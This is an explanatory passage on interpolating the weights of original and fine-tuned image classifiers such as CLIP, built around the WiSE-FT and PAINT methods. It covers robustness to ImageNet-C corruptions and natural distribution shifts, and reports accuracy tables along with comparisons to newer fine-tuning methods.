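# Interpolating the weights of original and fine-tuned image classifiers for robustness under distribution shift

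## Fine-tuning, distribution shift and ImageNet-C

Weight interpolation combines two neural networks into one by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In image classification, researchers mostly use it on an original model and a copy that they have fine-tuned, or trained further, on new images. Fine-tuning usually makes a classifier better on the new images but often makes it worse on images that look different from them. Averaging the two models' weights is an attempt to keep the improvement and reverse the decline. It needs no training beyond the fine-tuning, and the combined model runs as fast as either model alone.

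### Weights, layers and fine-tuning

An image classifier turns the pixel values of a picture into one score per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. The calculation passes through a stack of layers. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, write a simplified layer, number l in the stack, as

f_l(x) = σ(W_l x)

where x is the list of numbers coming out of the layer below, W_l is a grid of weights, and σ is a simple function that acts on each number separately (a common choice replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone). Without σ the whole stack would reduce to multiplication by a single grid, and extra layers would add nothing. With it, the scores depend on the weights in a tangled way, and it is hard to tell in advance what a given change to the weights will do. Real networks have more parts than this, but their weights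 are still grids of numbers arranged in layers. The symbol θ stands for all of them together.

Training from scratch starts with random weights. The computer runs labelled images through the network, measures how little probability the correct classes received, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce this error. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure but starts with the weights of an already trained network, the original model. It changes the weights but not the network's structure. The weight update is the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights. End-to-end fine-tuning can change every layer. A lighter variant trains only the last layer, which turns the network's internal description of the image into class scores, and keeps the other layers fixed.

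### How CLIP classifies an image

Many of the experiments on weight interpolation start from CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP's two networks are an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns text into a vector of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained both on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. Within each batch, training raised the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) between each image and its own text, and lowered it for all the mismatched pairs.

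A model trained like this can classify pictures it has no labels for. The user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}.", the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the model predicts the class whose vector is closest to the image's. A bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, uses "crane" for both the bird and the machine. Using the sentence instead of the bare name raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 different sentences added another 3.5.

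This is zero-shot classification, and CLIP used this way, without training for the task, is called the zero-shot model. The best version of CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as the original ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. A new list of names makes a new classifier, so CLIP is not limited to a fixed set of classes.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) treats the same calculation as an ordinary last layer. The text vectors for the class names form the columns of a matrix, and the image vector is multiplied by that matrix. One can then fine-tune CLIP like any other classifier.

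There is good reason to fine-tune CLIP, because the zero-shot model is weak on some tasks, such as classifying satellite photographs, recognizing German traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) note in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* that it does worse on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, than logistic regression on the raw pixels. Training from scratch with better data would be a more thorough solution, but the largest CLIP models took between 12 and 18 days to train on hundreds of GPUs.

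### Synthetic and natural distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) sorts shifts into two kinds. A synthetic shift comes from deliberately altering existing images, for instance by adding noise. A natural shift arises between sets of unaltered images that people collected in different ways or from different sources.

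The standard synthetic test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the ImageNet validation images and corrupted them by computer in 15 ways, which fall into four families:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
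- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

ImageNet-C applies each of its 15 corruptions at five severities, giving 75 corrupted versions of the ImageNet validation set. Each version has 50,000 images, so a full evaluation requires classifying 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure a model's robustness to corruptions that were not in its training data.

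ImageNet-C results are summarized with one of two scores, one where lower is better and one where higher is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich use the first kind, the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption, they add up the model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012, so that hard corruptions such as fog don't outweigh easy ones such as brightness. The mCE is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7. On clean images, ResNet-50's error rate is 23.9%, a little over half of AlexNet's 43.5%, so much of the progress on clean images had not carried over to corrupted ones.

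Many later papers skip the division and report plain accuracy averaged over all corruptions and severities, where higher is better. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) does this over 19 corruptions, because it includes the spare one that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for each family. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also uses 19. Two ImageNet-C figures are comparable only if they cover the same corruptions and are averaged the same way.

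Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer a real shift for models trained on web data, such as CLIP, because the web is full of blurred and heavily compressed pictures. If so, a CLIP model that loses accuracy on ImageNet-C after fine-tuning has probably lost something it had learned before. ImageNet-C would then be a weak test of how CLIP handles unfamiliar images, but still usable for measuring damage done by fine-tuning.

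Five test sets of natural shifts recur in this literature:

- **ImageNet-V2.** Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection process to get 10,000 new photographs, and found accuracy 11 to 14 points lower on them.
- **ImageNet-R.** Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gathered 30,000 renditions (paintings, embroidery, toys, tattoos) of 200 ImageNet classes.
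- **ImageNet-A.** Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 classes because ResNet-50 models got them wrong; they estimate human accuracy at about 90%.
- **ImageNet-Sketch.** Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, used image searches to collect 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.
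- **ObjectNet.** Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, had people photograph objects in their own homes, with randomly assigned backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints; the 50,000 photographs cover 313 classes, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet.

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic corruptions mostly didn't carry over to natural shifts. In the paper that introduced ImageNet-R, however, training a ResNet-50 on artificially distorted images cut its error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to as low as 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes barely changed (7.9% and 8.0%). Similar training did little for a storefront classifier trained on North American photographs and tested on French ones. Distorted training images seem to help when texture and fine detail change, but much less when the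 objects themselves change. ImageNet-C scores are therefore poor evidence of performance on sketches or odd viewpoints, and vice versa.

### Effective robustness

Raw accuracy under a shift is an imperfect measure of robustness, because models that are better on ordinary images tend to be better on shifted ones too. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues found that a linear fit closely predicts a model's accuracy on the new images as 1.11 times its accuracy on the original ones, minus 20.2 points. For a ResNet-152 with 78.3% accuracy on the original images, the fit predicts 66.7% on the new ones, and the model got 67.0%.

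Taori and colleagues turned this regularity into a yardstick. They fit a baseline β to standard models, those trained on ImageNet without any special measure for robustness. Given an accuracy on the reference data, β returns the accuracy under shift that such a model would be expected to have. The effective robustness of a model f is whatever it achieves beyond that:

ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f))

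Acc_ref is accuracy on the reference test set and Acc_shift is accuracy on the shifted one. If the shifted set has only 200 classes, Acc_ref must be measured on the same 200 classes.

To illustrate the measure with invented numbers, suppose the baseline for some shift is β(x) = 1.2x − 34, with accuracies in percent.

| Invented model | Acc_ref | Acc_shift | Baseline β | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 60 | 50 | +10 |
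| Fine-tuned | 80 | 63 | 62 | +1 |
| Damaged | 60 | 50 | 38 | +12 |

The fine-tuned model classifies more shifted images correctly than the original, but its effective robustness is close to zero, because a standard model with 80% accuracy on the reference data would already reach 62% under the shift. The damaged model has the highest ρ of the three but the lowest accuracy on both test sets. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy under shift compared with the model before the intervention. Here it is +3 for the fine-tuned model and −10 for the damaged one. They say an intervention should improve both measures.

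The baseline is an empirical fit and is not always a straight line. On ImageNet-A, models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance and stronger ones improve steeply, because the dataset was built from images that ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit the baseline there in two pieces.

Zero-shot CLIP is far above the baseline. Radford and colleagues found that it shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. They then trained a new last layer on ImageNet, keeping CLIP's image encoder frozen. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points to 85.4%, and also raised it on ImageNet-V2, whose images most resemble the training data. Accuracy fell on the other four sets, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on the sketches, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on the renditions in ImageNet-R. Almost all of CLIP's advantage in effective robustness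 disappeared.

Radford and colleagues did not claim to know why. One possible reason is that the new layer picks up cues that work only within ImageNet, as a classifier might recognise a cow by the green pasture around it. Their experiment also left open whether end-to-end fine-tuning behaves the same way. Wortsman and colleagues later found that it can reduce robustness too, by an amount that depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step). Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) still take this trade-off as their starting point in *TRACER*, a new method for fine-tuning CLIP.

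### The interpolation formula and three aims

Write θ₀ for the weights of the original model and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned model. Weight interpolation builds a third model with weights

θ_α = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

The mixing coefficient α ranges from 0, which gives the original model, to 1, which gives the fine-tuned one. Interpolation adds a fraction α of each weight's fine-tuning update to its original value. If a weight was 0.40 before fine-tuning and 0.60 after, α = 0.25 sets it to 0.45. The formula applies to a whole network or a single layer. It does not guarantee a good classifier, because a network's scores are not a linear function of its weights, and the midpoint between two good sets of weights could in principle be useless.

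Researchers have used this one formula for three different purposes.

One goal of interpolating the weights is more robustness on the fine-tuned task. For example, someone who fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet may want higher ImageNet accuracy and a model that still recognises the same classes in sketches, renditions and unusual photographs. Wortsman and colleagues designed WiSE-FT for this goal. The relevant measurements are Acc_ref and Acc_shift, which both concern the fine-tuned task.

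Another goal is to add a new task without losing old ones. Ilharco and colleagues, whose method is called PAINT, distinguish a patching task, on which the model should improve, from a supported task, on which it already does well and must not get worse. The patching task might be reading house numbers and the supported task ImageNet. Fine-tuning on house numbers can ruin the model's accuracy on ImageNet classes such as dogs and teapots, a problem known as forgetting. Fitting a new last layer for the ten digits would also remove the model's ability to classify images into any set of named classes, so they keep the layer made from class names and freeze it during fine-tuning.

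The remaining purpose is to edit a model, meaning to make a small, targeted correction, with limited damage. Brown and colleagues, who interpolate a single layer, give the example of a classifier that recognises vehicles on roads but does noticeably worse when they are on snow. After the correction, they test robustness in two ways. They use corrupted images from all ImageNet classes to see whether the edit has hurt the model in general, and corrupted images of vehicles on snow to see whether the correction still works when the images are slightly blurred.

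A result for one of these aims cannot be assumed to hold for another without a test. A model that has learned house numbers and kept its accuracy on ImageNet's clean photographs may still have lost accuracy on ImageNet-C. A model fine-tuned on ImageNet that still recognises sketches of ImageNet classes may have become worse at satellite images, which nobody measures when the aim is robustness on ImageNet. A value of α that works well for one aim may also be a poor choice for another, because the aims are measured on different test sets.

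## Averaging a fine-tuned classifier with its zero-shot starting point

In 2021, Wortsman and colleagues proposed WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning) to keep the ImageNet accuracy CLIP gains from fine-tuning without the loss of robustness. The method fine-tunes the model as usual, then interpolates between the original and fine-tuned weights. The interpolation takes a few lines of code.

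### How WiSE-FT works

Fine-tuning starts from zero-shot CLIP, whose last layer consists of the text vectors for the ImageNet class names. Wortsman and colleagues train this classifier for 10 epochs (passes through the ImageNet training images), updating either all its layers or only the last one, which takes less compute.

Then they interpolate between the zero-shot and the fine-tuned weights. The default is α = 0.5, which is the plain mean.

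If only the last layer has changed, it is easy to work out what averaging does. Write g(x) for the image vector, and W₀ and W₁ for the last layer before and after fine-tuning. The blended model's class scores are

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α) · g(x)ᵀW₀ + α · g(x)ᵀW₁

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two models' scores. Suppose the zero-shot model gives a picture a score of 6 for "lemon" and 5 for "orange", and the fine-tuned model gives 4 and 7. With α = 0.5, the averaged scores are 5 and 6, so the prediction is "orange". Combining the outputs of several models, known as ensembling, is an old way to raise accuracy. It normally requires running every model on every image, but here a single matrix produces the combined scores.

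The equation fails for end-to-end fine-tuning, because the encoder's layers are not linear in their weights. Wortsman and colleagues therefore also tried averaging the scores of the zero-shot model and the end-to-end fine-tuned one. This gave a similarly good combination of accuracies, but running both networks takes twice the computation.

Averaging scores with zero-shot CLIP can also make a separately trained classifier more robust. An EfficientNet, which has a different design and so has no weights that correspond to CLIP's, had 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 62.3% on five natural shifts. Giving its scores and those of zero-shot CLIP equal weight changed these figures to 86.2% and 75.9%. The advantage of WiSE-FT is that it gets this kind of benefit from one network.

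### Accuracy on ImageNet and five natural shifts

The main experiment uses ViT-L/14@336px, the best of the original CLIP models. It is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into small square patches, here 14 pixels wide in an image 336 pixels wide. The accuracies, in percent, are:

| Model | ImageNet | Mean of five shifts | V2 | A | R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
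| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 77.7 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 72.6 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 |
| Last layer, α = 0.5 | 83.7 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 79.7 | 89.6 | 63.0 | 70.7 |
| End-to-end fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 65.4 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 |
| End-to-end, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 |

End-to-end fine-tuning raises the zero-shot model's accuracy by 9.6 percentage points on ImageNet but lowers it by an average of 4.8 points under distribution shift. The largest drop is on ImageNet-A, from 77.7% to 65.4%. Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models gives 79.9% on ImageNet-A, and the averaged model is more accurate than either of them on all six test sets.

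With last-layer fine-tuning, the blend at α = 0.5 is still 1.5 points less accurate on ImageNet than the fine-tuned model. At α = 0.8, the blend reaches 85.3% on ImageNet, slightly above the fine-tuned model, and 74.8% under shift, which is 2.2 points above it.

One might expect a compromise between two models to have a compromise accuracy. Someone who flipped a coin for each image, and used the zero-shot model on heads and the end-to-end fine-tuned model on tails, would get the plain mean of their accuracies: 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% under shift. The weight average is 5.4 and 5.9 points better than that. Wortsman and colleagues state the general pattern as their Observation 1. On ImageNet and each of the five shifts, for every α between 0 and 1,

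Acc(θ_α) ≥ (1 − α) · Acc(θ₀) + α · Acc(θ₁)

When the two endpoints are equally accurate, this amounts to linear mode connectivity, meaning that accuracy does not fall along the line between them.

Observation 2 is stronger. On each of the six test sets there is some α for which

Acc(θ_α) ≥ max{Acc(θ₀), Acc(θ₁)}

This does not follow from Observation 1. If the endpoints had 60% and 80% accuracy and the midpoint had 75%, the midpoint would beat the endpoints' average of 70% but not the better endpoint. Both observations are experimental findings rather than proven results, and neither holds for arbitrary pairs of networks. Averaging two networks trained from different random weights usually gives a model no better than chance. The reasons are in the section "Why models on the line between the two stay accurate".

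At α = 0.2, the blend has already made about two thirds of the total ImageNet gain from fine-tuning, reaching 83.2% accuracy, and its average accuracy under shift has risen to 76.7%. The average under shift peaks at 77.4% when α = 0.35, and ImageNet accuracy peaks at 87.1% for α between 0.6 and 0.7. At α = 0.8, the blend is still about as accurate under shift as the zero-shot model (73.3%), so all of the net loss of robustness occurs between α = 0.8 and the fully fine-tuned weights at α = 1.

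Wortsman and colleagues also report results for an "optimal α", which they choose separately for each column of the table by looking at the test accuracies. These results are an upper bound, and a single α chosen in advance will usually give slightly lower accuracy.

### Sensitivity to training settings

ImageNet accuracy is a poor indicator of how much robustness a model has lost in fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, for 10 epochs at two learning rates, 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶. The resulting models differed in accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift.

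Choosing settings by ImageNet accuracy alone can lead to a less robust model. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3·10⁻⁵ increased accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet but reduced it by 8 points under distribution shift.

WiSE-FT makes the choice of fine-tuning settings less important. Blends made from the model fine-tuned at the high learning rate, using different values of α, matched or beat everything the other settings could produce, including lower learning rates, fewer epochs, early stopping, and a penalty λ‖θ − θ₀‖² that discourages the weights from moving far from the zero-shot model. Trying another α also takes much less compute than trying another learning rate, because it needs no new training run.

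One alternative did keep up: an exponential moving average, a running average of the weights during training. Write w_t for the weights after t steps, with w₀ = θ₀. The running average starts at μ₀ = θ₀, and each step updates it by

μ_t = β · μ_{t−1} + (1 − β) · w_t

where β is a number slightly below 1. Unrolling this over T steps gives

μ_T = β^T · θ₀ + (1 − β^T) · w̄

where w̄ is an average of the weights during fine-tuning that favours the most recent ones. But this is just WiSE-FT with α = 1 − β^T, applied to w̄ instead of the final weights. For example, β = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps correspond to α ≈ 0.63. The one serious competitor in these experiments was weight interpolation in another form.

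### Other datasets and other models

Wortsman and colleagues tested six more shifts with other fine-tuning data. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust consist of video frames. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are new versions of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. FMoW contains satellite images, and the score below is accuracy in the worst region. iWildCam contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras at new locations, and its score is macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally.

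| Shifted test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 |
| YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 |
| FMoW | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| iWildCam | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |

The blend beats the fine-tuned model on all six shifted test sets, by 1.7 to 23.2 points, and loses at most 0.3 points on the unshifted test data. The 23.2-point gain, on YTBB-Robust, recovers only part of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning, which changed only the last layer for the two video sets. The blend is still 6.1 points below the zero-shot CLIP model, which would be the better choice for anyone who cared only about those videos.

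The results on iWildCam are more surprising. The zero-shot model is almost useless there, and the two models' scores average only 27.7, but the model with interpolated weights scores 46.1. Evidently, a starting model can contribute something useful even when it is bad at the task.

Averaging also helps on ordinary test images. On seven datasets, including ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and sets of cars, textures and food, the averaged model at α = 0.5 made between 4% and 49% fewer errors than the end-to-end fine-tuned model. For textures, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.6%. This seems odd at first, because fine-tuning is meant to improve accuracy on such images, and averaging moves the weights partway back toward their zero-shot values.

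Weight averaging also works for models other than CLIP. ALIGN and BASIC, like CLIP, are trained on images and text, but with different data. The remaining model in the table below, a ViT-H/14, was trained on JFT-300M, which has about 18,000 labelled classes and no captions. To get a zero-shot model from it, Wortsman and colleagues matched 973 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to JFT classes by hand and counted the other 27 as errors. Each cell gives accuracy on ImageNet, then mean accuracy over the five natural shifts.

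| Original model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 / 58.1 | 81.3 / 53.8 | 81.7 / 63.0 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 88.2 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 78.4 |
| JFT ViT-H/14 | 72.9 / 65.3 | 85.4 / 69.8 | 82.9 / 72.1 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 / 74.5 | 86.2 / 73.2 | 85.6 / 77.3 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 84.1 | 87.5 / 76.3 | 87.9 / 83.4 |

The averaged model is more accurate than the fine-tuned model under distribution shift in every row. Its ImageNet results are less consistent, and α = 0.5 lowers accuracy by 1.9 points for ALIGN and 2.5 for the JFT model. Most of this loss disappears at α = 0.8, where the JFT model reaches 85.2% on ImageNet and 72.0% under shift.

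BASIC-L is the strongest of the original models. Averaging it with its fine-tuned version at α = 0.5 gives higher accuracy on ImageNet than either model alone, but accuracy under distribution shift is 0.7 points below the zero-shot model's. Smaller values of α, up to about 0.35, improve on the zero-shot model on both measures, and accuracy under shift peaks at 85.0% with α between 0.1 and 0.2. Fine-tuning can add less when the original model is already accurate under shift.

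These eleven shifts are all natural and do not include ImageNet-C. Wortsman and colleagues focused on natural shifts because they consider them more representative of the real world when nobody is attacking the model. Robustness to natural shifts is poor evidence of robustness to synthetic ones like those in ImageNet-C, so the WiSE-FT results do not show how averaging affects accuracy on that benchmark.

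### Comparison with methods from 2026

WiSE-FT is now five years old, and researchers have since proposed many other ways to fine-tune CLIP robustly. Most change the training itself.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) presents one of these methods, SAE-FT. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that represents an image vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to recognisable things, such as ladders or red paint. SAE-FT trains this dictionary on zero-shot CLIP and then freezes it. During fine-tuning, it penalizes the model if an image activates features that it did not activate before, or if the image's vector changes in ways that the dictionary cannot express. It does not penalize the model for making an already active feature stronger or weaker.

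TRACER, the method of Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, continues CLIP's image-text training on ImageNet and adds a second goal of staying close to the outputs of a "teacher". The teacher's weights are an average of all the weights the model has had since fine-tuning began, with the earliest and latest counting more. TRACER therefore also uses weight averaging, but to guide training rather than to produce the final model.

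The table below compares these methods for CLIP ViT-B/16. It leaves out ObjectNet because Morelli and colleagues did not test on it. StarFT and CaRot also add constraints during training. Model Stock is closer to WiSE-FT because it averages the original weights with those of a few fine-tuned models.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of four shifts | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 81.7 | 64.4 | Wortsman and colleagues |
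| StarFT | 82.9 | 64.4 | Morelli and colleagues |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | Morelli and colleagues |
| Model Stock | 84.1 | 62.4 | Asadollahzadeh and colleagues |
| CaRot | 83.2 | 64.0 | Asadollahzadeh and colleagues |
| TRACER | 82.8 | 65.5 | Asadollahzadeh and colleagues |

Under shift, WiSE-FT is still within about a point of the best method here. Including ObjectNet leaves the gap about the same, with TRACER averaging 64.1% and WiSE-FT 63.0%. On ImageNet, WiSE-FT is at least 1.1 points behind every other method. A larger α does not fix this. WiSE-FT's ImageNet accuracy peaks at 82.6% when α = 0.7, but its mean over the four shifts then falls to about 62%.

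These comparisons are not entirely fair to WiSE-FT. Morelli and colleagues copied its ImageNet results from the 2021 paper, where the fine-tuned model that went into the average had a four-shift mean of about 54.9%. The plain fine-tuned model in their own table has 59.1%, with the same accuracy on ImageNet. These figures do not show how WiSE-FT would do if it started from that better model. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues leave WiSE-FT out of their ImageNet comparisons for ViT-B/16, and they use yet another training recipe. Results for the same method also vary between the two papers. CaRot's accuracy on ImageNet-R is 76.2% in one and 77.7% in the other, so differences of a few tenths of a point in the table should not count for much.

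Some of the newer methods' complexity may also be unnecessary. When Morelli and colleagues replaced SAE-FT's dictionary with a simple penalty on the squared change in the image vector, they got 82.8% on ImageNet and 64.5% under shift. They call SAE-FT's improvement over such penalties marginal and say its main advantage is control over which features change. TRACER takes about 22 minutes per epoch on one H100 GPU, compared with 16 for plain fine-tuning, while WiSE-FT adds no training time.

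It does clearly worse on the satellite and wildlife images when the model is small. With ViT-B/16, Morelli and colleagues report these results, where "new" means the shifted test set:

| Method | iWildCam | iWildCam, new | FMoW | FMoW, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 47.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 38.6 | 30.8 | 61.5 | 40.3 |
| WiSE-FT, best α | 44.8 | 33.1 | 69.2 | 42.1 |
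| SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 | 69.2 | 42.8 |

On iWildCam, α = 0.5 now lowers the scores on both test sets, whereas it raised both for the larger CLIP model in the 2021 experiments. This is probably because the smaller zero-shot model is even weaker at this task, scoring 8.7 instead of 15.1 on the unshifted images. The row for the best α (0.8 on iWildCam, 0.9 on FMoW) also looks strange, because α = 1 is the fine-tuned model itself, and the best blend should never be worse than that. The best-α and fine-tuned rows probably come from different training runs, since Morelli and colleagues took the fine-tuned results from an earlier paper.

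The WiSE-FT blend also stays closer to the original model than plain fine-tuning does. Centered kernel alignment, which equals 1 when two models arrange a set of images in the same way, was 0.40 between zero-shot CLIP and the fine-tuned model, and 0.83 between zero-shot CLIP and the blend. In the blend, 43% of the original dictionary features were still active, compared with 19% in the fine-tuned model.

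Weight averaging also partly restores accuracy on datasets not used in fine-tuning. Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on four other datasets, including CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, using class names as in zero-shot CLIP. Average accuracy was 86.7% for zero-shot CLIP, 83.1% after plain fine-tuning, 86.5% with WiSE-FT and 87.8% with SAE-FT.

Nothing forces a choice between WiSE-FT and a better way of training, since one can fine-tune with the new method and average afterwards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, tried this. They blend pairs of training images in varying proportions and record how the model's outputs change along the way from one image to the other. To these outputs they fit a polynomial, a sum of terms c_k·T_k in which T_k has degree k, and add a penalty proportional to

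ED = Σ_k k · |c_k|

This quantity, called the effective degree, is small when the outputs change smoothly between the two images and large when they oscillate.

Without averaging, the penalty raised ViT-B/16 from 81.35% to 82.19% on ImageNet and from 53.69% to 55.29% on the five natural shifts. Zhang and colleagues then interpolated each fine-tuned model with zero-shot CLIP. Over the whole range of α, the blends with the penalized model had a better combination of the two accuracies than the blends with the ordinary one, so the penalty and WiSE-FT work together. Averaging seems to help more than the penalty. Under shift, averaging at α = 0.5 added 9.2 points to the fine-tuned model from 2021, which had almost the same accuracies (81.3% and 53.8%) as the ordinary model here, while the penalty added 1.6 points.

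## Adding a new task to CLIP without losing the old ones

Wortsman and colleagues mainly tested WiSE-FT on different kinds of images of the same classes. Ilharco and colleagues used WiSE-FT's formula in PAINT ("patching with interpolation") to improve CLIP on a patching task without making it worse at supported tasks. The patching and supported tasks need not share any classes.

### Fine-tuning with a frozen last layer

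PAINT fine-tunes CLIP on the new task, called the patching task, and then interpolates between the original and fine-tuned weights. The user chooses the mixing coefficient α by testing different values on held-out images from the patching task and a supported task, which is one CLIP already handles well.

Unlike WiSE-FT, PAINT trains only the image encoder and keeps the last layer, which is made of text vectors, fixed. For house numbers, the image encoder has to learn to map a picture of a 7 to a vector close to the one that CLIP's text encoder already produces for that digit.

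The text encoder therefore has the same weights in both models, and interpolation leaves them unchanged, since (1 − α)w + αw = w. At every α, the user can still type in a new list of class names and get a classifier for it. Ilharco and colleagues found a negligible difference in accuracy between frozen and trainable last layers when the new task was classifying handwritten digits, satellite images or scenes. Freezing also saves time, because the text vectors only have to be computed once per task.

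Fine-tuning takes 2,000 steps of 128 images each. For ViT-L/14, the largest model in these experiments, the original training took about 10,000 times as much computation.

The method also works on classifiers with a fixed set of classes. Ilharco and colleagues took vision transformers trained only on ImageNet, added ten outputs for the digits, and fine-tuned all the weights on MNIST. After interpolation, the models were more than 99% accurate on MNIST and had lost less than a percentage point on ImageNet.

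### Results on nine tasks

Ilharco and colleagues chose tasks to patch by comparing zero-shot CLIP with linear probes, which are final layers trained for a task on top of a frozen encoder. They selected the nine tasks on which the probe was more than 10 points better. Five others served as supported tasks: ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food101 (dishes) and STL-10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle).

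These are the accuracies of ViT-L/14 on the nine patching tasks, in percent, before patching and with a separate fine-tuned model for each task:

| Task | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Cars (196 models) | 77.8 | 92.8 |
| DTD (textures) | 55.4 | 83.7 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images, 10 classes) | 60.3 | 99.2 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 50.6 | 99.3 |
| KITTI (distance to the nearest car) | 26.0 | 86.4 |
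| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 76.4 | 99.8 |
| RESISC45 (aerial images, 45 classes) | 71.0 | 96.9 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 68.3 | 82.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 58.6 | 98.0 |

PAINT keeps most of these gains. Applied to one task at a time, it raised accuracy on that task by 15 to 60 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. The largest gain was on KITTI, where the zero-shot model did about as well as random guessing among the four classes. On house numbers, the blend at α = 0.5 reached 97.5%, half a point below the fine-tuned model. Its ImageNet accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 75.5% for the original model.

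In these results, "preserved" means only that the model is still about as accurate on clean images from a supported task. It may still lose other abilities. The same house-number blend that lost almost nothing on ImageNet lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 78.3% to 75.1%. The traffic-sign blend at the same α lowered it further, to 73.2%, whereas one blend with the EuroSAT model raised it to 80.6%. Averaged over the nine patching tasks, the results were similar whichever supported task Ilharco and colleagues used. These figures don't cover blurred or noisy images, which are discussed in the section "Changing and interpolating a single layer".

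### Other ways to limit forgetting

Ilharco and colleagues found that interpolating between the original weights and those of a single fine-tuned model could match the trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and accuracy on the old ones achieved by early stopping, lower learning rates or a penalty on moving the weights. WiSE-FT had also compared well with these alternatives.

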